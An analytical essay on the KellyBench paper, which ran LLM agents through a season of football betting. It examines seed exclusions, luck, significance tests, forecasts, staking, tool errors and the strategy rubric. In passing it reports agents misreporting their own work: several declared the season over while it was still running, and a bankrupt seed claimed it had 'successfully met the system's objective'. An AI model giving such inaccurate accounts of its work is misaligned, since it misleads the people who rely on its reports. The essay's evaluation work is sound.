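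ReAct is a simple loop in which the model writes down a thought, calls a tool and receives a result. The harness adds all of this to a history that the model rereads before its next step. Eventually the history outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. In *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed having a language model summarize the history when it approaches this limit. The harness then discards the history, and the agent starts again with only its original instructions and the summary. This process can repeat as often as necessary.

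Wu and colleagues tested ReSum on web-search agents and found that, without extra training of the agents, it improved on ReAct by an average of 4.5% across three benchmarks. But those agents could make at most 60 tool calls, and a KellyBench season takes 500 to 1,000. Wu and colleagues also trained a special model to write the summaries, because general-purpose models often had trouble separating key evidence from noise. The *Firehorse* documentation doesn't mention such a model and describes its ReSum only as a ReAct loop that compacts the history when the context fills up. So the original results are weak evidence that the method works over a whole season of betting.

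A poor summary does less damage in KellyBench than it would in a web search, because the agent's programs, trained models and notes stay on its computer. An agent that writes down why it adopted a rule can look up the reason months later. The computer has four processors, 16 GB of memory and the standard Python libraries for data analysis.

Grady and colleagues ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, which was "max" for Opus 4.6, "xhigh" for GPT-5.4, "high" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and thinking mode for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. These settings don't guarantee equal amounts of thinking. Anyone repeating the experiment has to set them explicitly, because *Firehorse* otherwise leaves each model on its provider's default.

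GPT-5.4 averaged 848 tool calls per season, so a season costing $2,000 works out to about $2.40 per call. Much of that cost probably comes from rereading the history on each call. If the history averaged 100,000 tokens, 848 calls would process about 85 million tokens, even though no season contained more than about 1.7 million distinct ones.

### From eight models to five

For v1.1, Grady and colleagues ran five seeds per model instead of v1's three, hoping to separate the models more clearly. They also dropped three of the original eight models, xAI's Grok 4.20, Arcee's Trinity and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which they say couldn't reliably complete the season.

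Two of Trinity's three seeds never placed a bet, because the agent either didn't find the betting tools or couldn't call them correctly. Two of Grok's seeds got stuck in loops and declared the season finished while it was still running, and the third went bankrupt. Grady and colleagues give no such details for Flash Lite, and the appendix that explains the change mentions only Trinity and Grok.

It makes sense to leave such runs out of a table of returns, because they would make a model's average a poor measure of its ability to bet. A Trinity seed that never bet still had its £220, a return of 0%. Even if the third seed had lost everything, Trinity's average would have been −33.3%, enough for third place in the v1.1 table. Counting each unfinished run as a total loss would instead have given Trinity −66.7% or worse, unless its third seed made a profit.

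The same standard could exclude models that stayed in. Three of Gemini 3.1 Pro's five seeds went bankrupt, and a bankrupt agent can't reach the end of the season. Grady and colleagues presumably meant to exclude models that couldn't operate the environment, not models that lost their money. But they describe Kimi K2.5's failures as "primarily infrastructural rather than strategic", which sounds much like the reason for excluding Trinity and Grok. Kimi's place at the bottom of the table partly reflects the kind of failure that got other models removed.

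The exclusions make agents in general look more competent, though they don't change the returns of the remaining five models, because each agent plays alone. Out of 25 seeds, Grady and colleagues count eight that declared the season over too early and 13 that failed to use the betting tools correctly, and neither count includes Grok or Trinity. A developer who wants to know whether an untested model can run a long task unattended should consider the excluded models too.

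### The results

All five remaining models lost money on average:

| Model | Average return | Best seed | Worst seed | Seeds ruined | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 848 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 564 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 753 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 734 |
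| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 636 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, one each from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. All five models date from early 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since, so the table doesn't show what current models can do.

The top two places changed between releases. In v1, Opus 4.6 led with an average loss of 11%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 13.6%, as AI Directory reported in April 2026. In v1.1, Opus 4.6's average barely changed, but GPT-5.4 moved into first place with an average loss of 7.9%.

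Two extra seeds probably caused the whole change. GPT-5.4's middle three seeds lost 13.6% on average, exactly the v1 figure. The simplest explanation is that General Reasoning kept the original three seeds and the two new ones happened to be the best and the worst. Two passages in the paper support this. In one, Gemini's 33.7% gain is still the best single result in the benchmark, although one GPT-5.4 seed gained 34.1%. In the other, Opus 4.6's best seed is a run that lost 0.2%, although a different one gained 21.5%. Both passages look left over from v1. If so, two of the three profitable seeds appeared only when General Reasoning ran each model twice more.

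GPT-5.4, like Opus 4.6, avoided ruin in all five seeds, according to both the paper's results table and its account of GPT-5.4's runs. The paper mistakenly says in one place that only Opus 4.6 did.

### How much of this is luck?

A simple example gives a sense of how far luck can move a season's return. Suppose an agent places 115 bets, GPT-5.4's average, at decimal odds of 3.0, and stakes 2% of its starting bankroll on each. Suppose also that the odds are fair, with no bookmaker's margin, so each bet wins one time in three. A winning £1 bet makes £2 and a losing one costs £1, for an average profit of zero. The variance, the average squared distance from that zero, is

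⅓ × 2² + ⅔ × 1² = 2

The standard deviation for one bet is the square root of the variance, or about 1.41 times the stake. For the total of independent bets, it grows with the square root of the number of bets, so for 115 bets it is 1.41 × √115, or about 15.2 stakes. At 2% per stake, that is about 30 percentage points.

An agent with no edge would therefore finish between −30% and +30% in about two-thirds of seasons. GPT-5.4 usually staked 4% to 8% of its bankroll, which would make the swings even larger at the same odds.

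With a standard deviation of 30 points, the best and worst of five independent results would typically be about 70 points apart. GPT-5.4's five seeds span 67 points and Opus 4.6's span 66. Luck alone could produce spreads that large, although the seeds used different strategies, some surely better than others.

Averaging over five independent seeds reduces the standard deviation from about 30 points to about 14, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 19. GPT-5.4's lead over Opus 4.6 is 3.3 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. General Reasoning would need about 670 seeds of each model for a lead of that size to equal two standard deviations, and the GPT-5.4 runs alone would cost about $1.3 million.

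The same arithmetic makes it hard to be sure that GPT-5.4 would lose money over many seasons. Its average of −7.9%, give or take 14 points, is compatible with a small true profit. The argument that it has no edge therefore depends partly on other evidence, mainly that its forecasts were less accurate than the market's on the bets it placed.

The lower part of the table is more informative. Opus 4.6 finished 55 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly three standard deviations in this example. All six ruined seeds belonged to the bottom three models. If the six ruined seeds had been spread at random among the 25, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 would both have avoided ruin only about 3% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because those two models were singled out after the results were known.

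### One bet on Aston Villa

GPT-5.4's lead comes largely from a single bet. Its best seed staked 8% of its bankroll on every bet and at one point had £496, more than double the £220 it started with. It then lost heavily, including ten bets in a row in March and April, a streak that shrinks a bankroll by 57% at that stake.

The seed recovered with a bet of £8.64 at odds of 10.0 on Arsenal's home match against Aston Villa, almost certainly on Villa to win. The stake was apparently 8% of a £108 bankroll, which was less than half of what the seed started with. The bet won and returned £86.40, taking the bankroll to about £186. A loss would have left about £99.

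It finished the season with £295, a gain of 34.1%. If the Villa bet had lost and the seed had still staked 8% of its bankroll on the same other bets, every later balance would have been smaller by a factor of 186/99, or 1.87. It would have finished with about £158, a loss of 28%. GPT-5.4's average would then have been about −20%, well behind Opus 4.6. The Villa bet's odds of 10.0 implied about a 9.5% chance of winning, after allowing for the bookmaker's margin.

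The bet may still have been a good one at the price, and a strategy of backing outsiders depends on occasional wins like this. But one seed contains so few of them that a single match can decide which model comes first.

### Why five seeds are fewer than they seem

The calculations above treat seeds as independent, but they aren't, because every seed faces the same fixtures, odds and results. Seeds differ only because a language model's output varies from run to run, so it builds different programs and places different bets. If all five seeds of a model had backed Villa that day, all five would have won, and their similar results would have come from one football match.

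Statisticians can express this as an effective number of runs. If the results of n seeds have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With five seeds and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or about 1.7. The true correlation is unknown and probably differs between models. An agent that builds much the same program every time has a high one, so its seeds agree closely and look more reliable than they are.

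When two models bet in similar ways on the same matches, a surprising result hurts both, so comparing them is fairer than if each had played a different season. Sharing matches helps less in judging whether either model could make money in another season.

### What the significance tests compare

Grady and colleagues tested every pair of models by pooling the daily log returns from each model's five seeds. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares each daily return of one model with each daily return of the other and counts how often the first is higher. The resulting p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if both sets of returns came from the same distribution. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant:

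| | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.209 | 0.057 | <0.001 | 0.002 |
| Opus 4.6 | | 0.010 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| GLM-5 | | | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | | | 0.736 |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 don't differ significantly from each other, but both differ significantly from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. GLM-5 is harder to place because it differs significantly from Opus 4.6, while its difference from GPT-5.4 falls just short of significance.

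These p-values include a correction for the number of tests. With ten pairs of models, the Holm–Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next by nine, and so on. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 has the second-largest p-value, which the correction doubled from about 0.10. Comparing all eight models would have meant 28 pairs and a stricter correction, so dropping three models made it easier for the remaining differences to count as significant.

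Grady and colleagues acknowledge that pooling may overstate significance because the seeds share a schedule. Five seeds over 120 matchdays give up to 600 returns per model, and the test counts each return as separate evidence even though they all come from the same 120 sets of match results.

Because the test uses only the order of the returns, it also ignores how much an agent won or lost each day. The paper doesn't discuss this weakness. Suppose an agent places one bet per matchday at odds of 8.0, stakes 1% of its bankroll and has a true 15% chance of winning. This strategy has an edge of 20% and would typically grow the bankroll by about 21% over 120 matchdays, but it loses on 85% of days. On most days, its return would be lower than that of an agent that bets pennies and whose returns stay near zero, so the test would favour the second agent.

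This may explain why GPT-5.4 has a better average than Opus 4.6 but a weaker p-value against GLM-5. The test shows that the models' typical betting days differ, but it doesn't directly show that one model grows its money faster, which is what KellyBench rewards. Comparing total growth per season would be more relevant, but it would have little statistical power with five seeds per model, some of which ended in ruin.

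### Could Opus 4.6 make a profit?

Grady and colleagues used a bootstrap, which creates simulated seasons by resampling real ones, to estimate how much Opus 4.6's result might vary. Each simulation picks one of the five seeds at random and builds a season by randomly drawing daily returns from it, so a very good day may appear twice or not at all. About 33% of the 50,000 simulated seasons made a profit.

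The simulations contain no information beyond the five seeds, so this result doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 has a one-in-three chance of profiting in a new season. One fifth of the simulations draw on the seed that gained 21.5%. Another fifth draw on the seed that lost 0.3%, and roughly half of those should end in profit. A sixth real seed could change the one-in-three figure noticeably. Every simulated day also comes from 2023–24, so the bootstrap can't show what would happen in a season that played out differently.

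The 33% is not a sign of skill either. Opus 4.6 averaged 202 bets per season. A bettor with no edge who placed that many equal bets at odds of 3.0, and paid KellyBench's 5.3% margin, would still make a profit about 30% of the time.

By the same calculation, 25 bettors with no edge, placing as many bets as the five models did, would have about seven profitable seasons between them. The agents had three. This could be bad luck, especially since they all bet on the same matches, but large stakes also reduce the share of seasons that end in profit.

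### An unusually high-scoring season

The 2023–24 season averaged 3.28 goals per match, compared with a historical average of 2.67. Over 380 matches, that is about 230 extra goals.

The Poisson distribution, which the Dixon-Coles model uses for each team's goals, also works for the total in a match. It assumes that goals arrive independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the chance of two goals or fewer is

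e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

where the three terms in brackets correspond to no goals, one goal and two goals. With λ = 2.67 the result is 50%, which leaves a 50% chance of over 2.5 goals. With λ = 3.28 it is 36%, so the chance of over 2.5 goals rises to 64%.

Chance alone can't explain a change this large. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the average, so a season expected to produce 1,015 goals has a standard deviation of √1,015, or about 32. An excess of 230 is more than seven standard deviations. The scoring rate had changed, so a program that relied on the long-run average would have underestimated scoring all season.

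Opus 4.6's bet on under 2.5 goals in the opening match shows how much this could cost. Its program gave that outcome a 49.5% chance, close to the historical rate, and calculated an edge of 8.9% at odds of 2.2. The market's rescaled probability was 43.2%. If the true chance was 36%, the average for the season, the expected loss at those odds was about 20% of the stake.

The opposite mistake, a crude preference for goals, could have looked like skill. With a 5.3% margin, someone who bet on over 2.5 goals in every match would have broken even if the market had put the average chance at 60.5%. If the market's average was lower because bookmakers were slow to adjust, an agent could have made money all season this way. Grady and colleagues don't report how this strategy would have done, but anyone with the season's odds could work it out.

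More goals also mean fewer draws, because there are more ways for the scores to differ. For two evenly matched teams, the chance of a draw under the Poisson formula is 26.0% at the historical scoring rate and 23.1% at the 2023–24 rate, which would mean about 11 fewer draws in a season. The 2023–24 season had 82 draws, compared with an average of 97. An agent that bet on a draw in every match, at odds that were fair for 97 draws, would have lost about 15% of its stakes, even without the bookmaker's margin.

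Some errors lost more money than they would in a typical season because all three promoted clubs were relegated and there were few draws. A program that overestimated scoring and the promoted clubs might have ranked high in a season when scoring was average and those clubs did well.

However, KellyBench is meant to test whether agents notice change, and the rise in goals was visible early. If the first 100 matches averaged 3.28 goals, the standard deviation of that average would be about 0.18, and the gap of 0.61 from the historical rate would already be more than three times that. An agent that retrained its model or counted goals could have adjusted by late autumn. A season like this is therefore a good test of adaptation, but a poor guide to how much money a given mistake loses on average.

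### More seasons or more seeds?

Grady and colleagues agree that they would ideally use more seasons. At $2,000 per seed, repeating all 25 runs on another season would cost up to $50,000, though some models are probably cheaper than GPT-5.4.

KellyBench could also have run each model once in each of five seasons, at about the same cost as five seeds of one season. Each model would then face a wider range of scoring rates, promoted clubs and surprise results, and all the models would still face the same matches. This design would give less information about how much a model's behaviour varies when nothing else changes, which is useful to know when one seed gains 34% and another loses 33%. But the extra seasons would probably help more than the extra seeds in judging whether a model has an edge.

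KellyBench's three training seasons could also be used to test any model that hasn't trained on them, but recent seasons such as 2021–22 and 2022–23 would be closer to the current test. General Reasoning could add them without changing the rules, because the match data it gives agents already include the results and odds.

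## Did agents lose through forecasts, staking or tool use?

Replaying more seasons would show whether agents keep losing, but not why. An agent can lose because its forecasts are worse than the bookmakers', because it stakes too much on them, or because it mishandles the tools that place its bets. Grady and colleagues mainly blame the forecasts and say poor risk management often made the losses worse. Their figures mostly support this. Bad forecasts are the most likely reason that all five models lost money on average, while staking and tool errors help explain why agents lost everything on some seeds.

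### Forecasts

Grady and colleagues compared each model's forecasts with the market's by subtracting the market's log loss from the model's on the bets the model placed. A positive gap means the market's forecasts were better.

| Model | Log-loss gap | Forecast that would give this gap if the true chance were 33% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.016 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.016 | 42% |
| GLM-5 | +0.054 | 50% |
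| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.068 | 52% |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.080 | 53% |

The last column illustrates the size of the gaps using a bet that the odds correctly give a one-in-three chance of winning. A model that puts the chance at 42% has an expected log loss 0.016 higher than the market's, and at 53% the difference is 0.080. The real gaps are averages over many bets, so a few very bad forecasts could account for much of a model's gap.

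The models rank in the same order by this measure as by average return, apart from the tie at the top. That fits the view that poor forecasts caused the losses, but the evidence is weak because there are only five models and a model that forecasts badly probably does other things badly too.

The gaps also make the models' forecasts look worse than they are overall, because they cover only the matches an agent bet on, where its forecasts are most likely to be wrong. The GPT-5.4 seed that later switched to penny bets found a gap of only 0.003 in its own tests, which presumably included matches it would have skipped. The larger figure, from matches the agent bet on, is more relevant to the losses because an agent loses nothing on a match it skips.

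A positive log-loss gap doesn't prove that the bets were bad, though. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster puts an event at 90%, the market puts it at 50% and the true chance is 60%. The market is much closer to the truth, but a £1 bet on the event at even money still earns 20p on average. If the forecaster trusts the 90% and follows full Kelly, however, it would stake 80% of its bankroll, and a series of such bets would typically shrink the bankroll by about 25% per bet. The gap therefore doesn't show whether an agent backed the wrong outcomes or backed the right ones with too much confidence.

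Gu and colleagues also describe the reverse case, a forecaster who beats the market on squared error but loses money with Kelly stakes. That forecaster's log loss is worse than the market's, so measuring log loss would have revealed the problem. Log loss is therefore a sensible measure for an environment built around the Kelly criterion.

Profit per pound staked would be a better measure of the bets themselves. The nearest published figure is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much returns vary. Grady and colleagues calculate it from individual bets, and it was −0.35 for GPT-5.4 and +0.96 for the human quant. They don't say whether they measured each return against the stake or the bankroll, and they give no figure for the other four models.

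### Backtests that were too good

Most agents tested their strategies on past matches before the season, and the tests often showed a profit that later disappeared. In seven of the 25 seeds, one cause was label leakage, which happens when the match results a model is supposed to predict (the labels) influence it before the test. Leakage makes the model look far better than it is.

The best Opus 4.6 seed produced the most extreme backtest, with a return of 9,858%, enough to turn £220 into about £21,900. The agent had added a calibration step, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often outcomes occur, and had fitted it on the full training set. The backtest therefore included matches whose results had already shaped the forecasts. A return that large should have prompted the agent to look for a mistake, but the agent ran the program unchanged all season.

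That seed still gained 21.5%. Grady and colleagues credit its cautious staking, quarter Kelly with a limit of 8% of the bankroll per bet. Cautious staking can keep a bettor with a real edge from overbetting, but it can't make losing bets profitable on average, so the seed must have had some edge or good luck. One season isn't enough to tell which.

Agents also made forecasting errors that were visible during the season, systematically misjudging draws or longshots in 22 of the 25 seeds. One GLM-5 seed gave every match a 25% chance of a draw, which is close to the historical average but wrong for an uneven match. At the opening match's draw odds of 5.5, a 25% chance would imply an edge of 37.5%. The seed wrote three critiques of its own work but never corrected the model. In them, it correctly identified the fixed draw rate and its overestimate of home advantage, noting, for example, that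 home teams it gave a 40% chance were winning only about 30% of the time.

### Staking

Grady and colleagues count nine seeds that placed bets without a principled way of sizing their stakes, and seven that wrote code for Kelly stakes but never used it. The categories can overlap, so between nine and 16 seeds had at least one of these problems.

An agent without an edge loses more when it stakes more. Over 115 bets with an average loss of 5% of each stake, its expected loss is about 11% of its bankroll if it stakes 2% of the bankroll on each bet, but about 37% if it stakes 8%. Full Kelly staking would be far worse for an overconfident agent. At fair odds, each full Kelly bet lowers the logarithm of the bankroll by the log-loss gap on average. With GPT-5.4's gap of 0.016, 115 such bets would typically lose about 84% of the bankroll, before counting the bookmaker's margin. GPT-5.4 lost much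 less, probably because it staked less, though it was also lucky.

GPT-5.4 discussed the Kelly criterion at length and then staked a fixed percentage of its bankroll, usually 4% to 8%. Its stakes didn't depend on the size of the edge, but they did shrink as the bankroll fell. One of the bankrupt Gemini 3.1 Pro seeds staked a flat £10, which was 4.5% of its starting bankroll but would be 20% of a £50 bankroll. It too had written Kelly code that it never ran. When it went bankrupt, it said it had "successfully met the system's objective".

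Another bankrupt Gemini seed staked 38% of its bankroll across 13 bets on the second matchday and never recovered. Even the profitable seed had a fault in its staking code, which calculated every stake as if the bankroll were £200. Its stakes therefore didn't grow as it won, which probably made its 33.7% gain smaller than it would otherwise have been.

Good staking rules couldn't make up for bad forecasts. One GLM-5 seed used quarter Kelly and still went bankrupt on matchday 76. Strict quarter-Kelly staking never takes a bankroll all the way to zero, so something else, such as rounding up the last few stakes, must have caused the final loss. But the bankroll could only have fallen that low through steady losses on bets where the agent saw an edge that didn't exist.

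### Tool use

The agents also made mistakes that had little to do with betting. In 13 seeds, they failed to use the betting tools correctly, and in eight they declared the season over while it was still running.

The most expensive mistake was in a Kimi K2.5 seed. It had built a forecasting model with 18 features and written a correct quarter-Kelly function, but it never ran its prediction program. As its history grew longer, it sent about 50 malformed commands in a row. One malformed call then placed £251 of its roughly £256 bankroll on Burnley against Luton. The seed had been roughly 16% ahead before that bet, and it ended the season bankrupt.

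That loss came from an accident with the betting tool, not from a forecast or a decision about how much to risk. The tool accepts any stake up to the full bankroll without asking for confirmation. A confirmation step for bets above, say, half the bankroll would probably have prevented the accident without ruling out any strategy. But leaving it out reveals that this can happen, which anyone thinking of giving an agent real money would want to know.

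The 13 seeds may include agents that rarely made mistakes, because a season is long. An agent that garbles one call in every 1,000 has about a 50% chance of garbling at least one in a 700-call season. Grady and colleagues also don't say how serious a mistake had to be to count, so the 13 may range from a seed with a single rejected bet to the Kimi seed, which collapsed.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies the mistakes agents make on long tasks. Problems with tools and the environment make up 6.9% of them, and mistakes about when to stop make up 2.7%. Such errors may be an equally small share of the mistakes in KellyBench, but they can be unusually expensive there because an agent can't take back a bet.

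Agents could have avoided wrongly declaring the season over, because the environment reports the date of the next matchday each time they advance. One Kimi seed wrote six "final season summary" documents. On the £100,000 scale, its bankroll fell from about £67,700 at the first to £15,700 at the last. Stopping early can improve the score of an agent that loses money on its average bet, and this seed would have finished with more if it had stopped for good after its first summary.

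### How much of the score is judgement?

A score that mixes failures in forecasting, staking and tool use is appropriate for someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a bankroll, because money lost to a garbled command is still lost. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model can reason about uncertainty needs to separate these failures, and can't do so from the final bankroll.

The Kimi seed that fell from £374 to £25 used a simple expected-goals model and won 62.3% of its bets, the highest rate of any seed. In mid-December, it abandoned the model, and its tool calls later broke down. Its return of about −89% reflects a promising start, a bad decision and a technical failure, and it is impossible to tell from the return alone how much each contributed.

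Betting returns are a noisy measure even when an agent's forecasts, staking and tool use all work. *Not feeling the buzz* (2023), which re-examines research on betting markets, cites earlier work showing that returns aren't a valid measure of a model's forecasting accuracy. It adds that a few unusual odds can have a large effect on returns. GPT-5.4's winning bet at odds of 10.0 had a large effect on its returns.

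In their World Cup test, Ding and Guo scored forecasts and bets separately. The four models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a lower squared error than the market, but their profit per dollar staked ranged from −18% to +10%. Claude Opus 4.8, which did worst, mentioned the odds in every forecast but placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite, and lost 24% of the money it staked on those bets. Each model placed only 55 to 104 bets and favourites did unusually well, so luck may explain much of the difference in profit. Even so, the published stakes let anyone recalculate the results under a different staking rule.

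General Reasoning could do something similar with its logs. It could first settle each seed's bets again with equal stakes to see whether the agent had picked good ones, then apply quarter Kelly to the agent's own forecasts and compare the result with the actual return. The difference would show how much the agent's staking and accidents had cost. This comparison wouldn't work for bets placed without a forecast.

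Reporting how each run ended would also help. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, does this for its failed runs. In 79% of them, the agent was still working when time ran out, and only 3% ended because of faults in the harness or the testing software. KellyBench's table of failures counts the seeds affected by each problem but doesn't show how much money each problem cost.

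The score probably measures judgement best for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which kept betting without a catastrophic accident, so their returns depend mainly on forecasts, stakes and luck. Kimi K2.5's score depends in large part on whether it could operate the tools for a whole season. That also took some judgement, because a careful agent would have checked that its program was running.

### Did adapting help?

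Grady and colleagues sorted the seeds by how much they adapted during the season. Fully adaptive seeds lost 11.1% on average, partly adaptive ones 49.6% and static ones 70.0%. This looks like strong support for updating a model as results come in.

However, most of the adaptive seeds came from the better models. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 together lost 9.6% on average, and the other three models lost 69.1%. Those averages are almost the same as those for adaptive and static seeds, respectively, so the difference between models could account for nearly all of the apparent benefit of adapting. Causation may also run the other way, since a seed that went bankrupt early had less time to adapt.

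Comparing seeds of the same model avoids the first problem, but the results are mixed. The only Gemini seed that retrained its model gained 33.7%, while the other four lost 91% on average. A GLM-5 seed that retrained after every matchday lost 29.7%, which was better than GLM-5's average but worse than its best seed. The most profitable Opus 4.6 seed never adapted. GPT-5.4's worst seed was the one that kept switching between betting rules, and an agent that adapts to a few dozen noisy results can end up reacting to luck.

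These examples also mix two kinds of adaptation. An agent can retrain its forecasting model on new matches, which a program can do automatically, or it can decide that the model isn't working and replace it. Replacing it takes more judgement, and only the strongest language models did it. One Opus 4.6 seed cut its stakes from 0.25 to 0.15 of the Kelly stake after heavy losses. Another replaced its forecasting model with a blend of a goals model and the odds.

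It isn't clear how many seeds retrained. Grady and colleagues write that the majority never updated their statistical models, but their table puts the number that never retrained at seven of 25. Their accounts of individual seeds mention retraining in seven (three GPT-5.4, two Opus 4.6, one GLM-5 and one Gemini), so the table may have counted the seeds that did retrain. If so, 18 of the 25 didn't, which would fit the text.

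### The sophistication rubric

A return can't show whether an agent lost because it bet badly or because the available data contained no edge. To address this, Grady and colleagues consulted people who had worked at leading quantitative betting funds and wrote a rubric, or marking scheme, for betting strategies. It has 45 criteria worth 52 points in total. They published four:

| Criterion | Points |
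|---|---|
| Kelly staking | 1 for full Kelly, 2 for fractional Kelly |
| Team ratings that change over time | 1 for a weighted average or Elo rating, 2 for a state-space model |
| A special approach for promoted teams | 1 |
| A correction for false positives when testing many ideas | 1 |

A state-space model treats a team's strength as a hidden quantity that drifts over time and estimates it from results.

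A strategy's sophistication score is the share of the 52 points it earns. All five models scored far below the human quant:

| Strategy | Sophistication score | Approximate points |
|---|---|---|
| Human quant | 73.1% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | 12 |
| GLM-5 | 17.3% | 9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.7% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 5 |

Grady and colleagues conclude that the models could have used the data better. This seems right, given how many ignored the player statistics or never ran code they had written. But a more sophisticated strategy wouldn't necessarily have made money. The best evidence that it would have is the quant's small profit on 39 bets, which could easily have been luck.

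Seeds with higher scores tended to have higher returns. About 8% of seeds with 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of those with five points or fewer. Those percentages are consistent with one bankruptcy among 12 or 13 seeds in the higher group and five among nine in the lower group, which would account for all six bankruptcies.

Part of this relationship is built into the rubric, which gives points for fractional Kelly, a staking method that makes ruin much less likely whatever the quality of the forecasts. Grady and colleagues acknowledge that the staking criteria probably explain the strong statistical link with ruin. They could test this by recalculating the scores without those criteria. Until they do, the result shows that careful betting helps agents survive, but not that better football models do. The comparison also has the same weakness as the one on adaptation,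 because the two models with the highest scores also had the two best returns.

The four published criteria account for six of the rubric's 52 points. Grady and colleagues withheld the rest to keep the benchmark useful for longer. This is a reasonable precaution against developers training for the rubric, but it means nobody else can check whether the withheld criteria are fair or repeat the scoring.

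The paper also doesn't say whether a person or a language model did the grading, or whether the grader knew each seed's return. A grader who knew that a seed had gone bankrupt might judge its strategy more harshly.

The choice of grader may not matter much if the criteria are clear. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of language models grade answers to 24 exam questions. The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of grader explained only 0.2%. But Lin's rubrics included an official answer, which accounted for most of their effect. Grading a KellyBench seed means searching a log of up to 1.7 million tokens for evidence of what the agent did. Even the criterion "Does the agent use Kelly staking?" is ambiguous for the seven seeds in which the agent wrote the code but never used it.

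Small differences between scores probably mean little. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) used rubrics to grade 770 long agent runs whose final answers could also be checked. High rubric scores went with correct answers, but scores still differed between models after controlling for how well each run did on the checkable part. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 in KellyBench by only about two points out of 52. The gap between either model and the human quant is much more convincing.

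The rubric also measures how closely an agent's methods resemble a professional's. An agent with an unusual but profitable method could score badly, and another could earn many points for techniques that didn't improve its forecasts.

### Did the setup hold the models back?

Grady and colleagues tested whether Opus 4.6 would do better with research papers to read or a better harness, using three seeds for each change. They then tried giving it the rubric.

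In the first trial, Opus 4.6 got the research report and more than 30 papers. It read the report but didn't read all the papers thoroughly. Its average final bankroll fell, and its sophistication score stayed at 29.5%, the same as in the three ordinary seeds used for comparison. Giving the agent papers wasn't enough to produce a better strategy, but the papers may still be useful, since the agent barely used many of them.

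In the second trial, Anthropic's Claude Code replaced the ReSum harness, and the average final bankroll was again lower than in the ordinary runs. The labels on the paper's chart indicate that these seeds also had the research papers. If so, the fair comparison is with the seeds that had the papers and ReSum, because the ordinary runs differed in both the harness and the papers.

Neither trial was large enough to detect a moderate improvement. The returns of the five ordinary Opus 4.6 seeds have a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, so the difference between their average and that of three new seeds has a standard deviation of about 18 points. A change would have had to raise the average return by roughly 36 points, from −11% to +25%, to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

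Other benchmarks give mixed evidence on how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three harnesses and also repeated runs without changing anything. On 45 hard coding tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same setup. They estimate that a study with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, so three seasons of betting looks like a very small trial.

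Liu and Han found some real harness effects, but their direction depended on the model. With one model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had hit a length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points above one of them. A trial on Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence about whether ReSum held back the other four models.

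Kimi K2.5 would have been a more informative choice, because its tool calls broke down as its history grew, and the harness manages that history. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on long AI research tasks, found that changing the harness had little effect on a model's best result in three runs but more on its average. This was especially true for a newer Kimi model, which did better with OpenCode or its own harness than with Claude Code. More consistent runs could matter a great deal in KellyBench, where one bad command can lose the whole bankroll.

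In the rubric trial, where Opus 4.6 had the marking scheme in its files, its sophistication score rose to 55.0% and its average return to −0.7%, although it didn't follow all the instructions. Some of the increase in score is to be expected, since the agent knew what would earn points. But the result also shows that Opus 4.6 could carry out many techniques it hadn't chosen without the rubric. Its score without the rubric therefore reflects weak planning more than a lack of technical skill.

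The improvement in returns is less certain, because a gain of about 10 points over three seeds could easily be chance. The rubric may also have helped mainly by making the agent more cautious. Smaller stakes and stricter tests would move a losing agent's return towards zero without giving it an edge, and the −0.7% return is slightly worse than a season of penny bets would produce. The paper doesn't report the log-loss gap for these three seeds, which would show whether their forecasts had improved.

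Grady and colleagues didn't test teams of agents, or systems that generate many candidate programs and keep improving the best ones. Such systems might do better at searching for useful features, but they would cost much more to run than a single agent.
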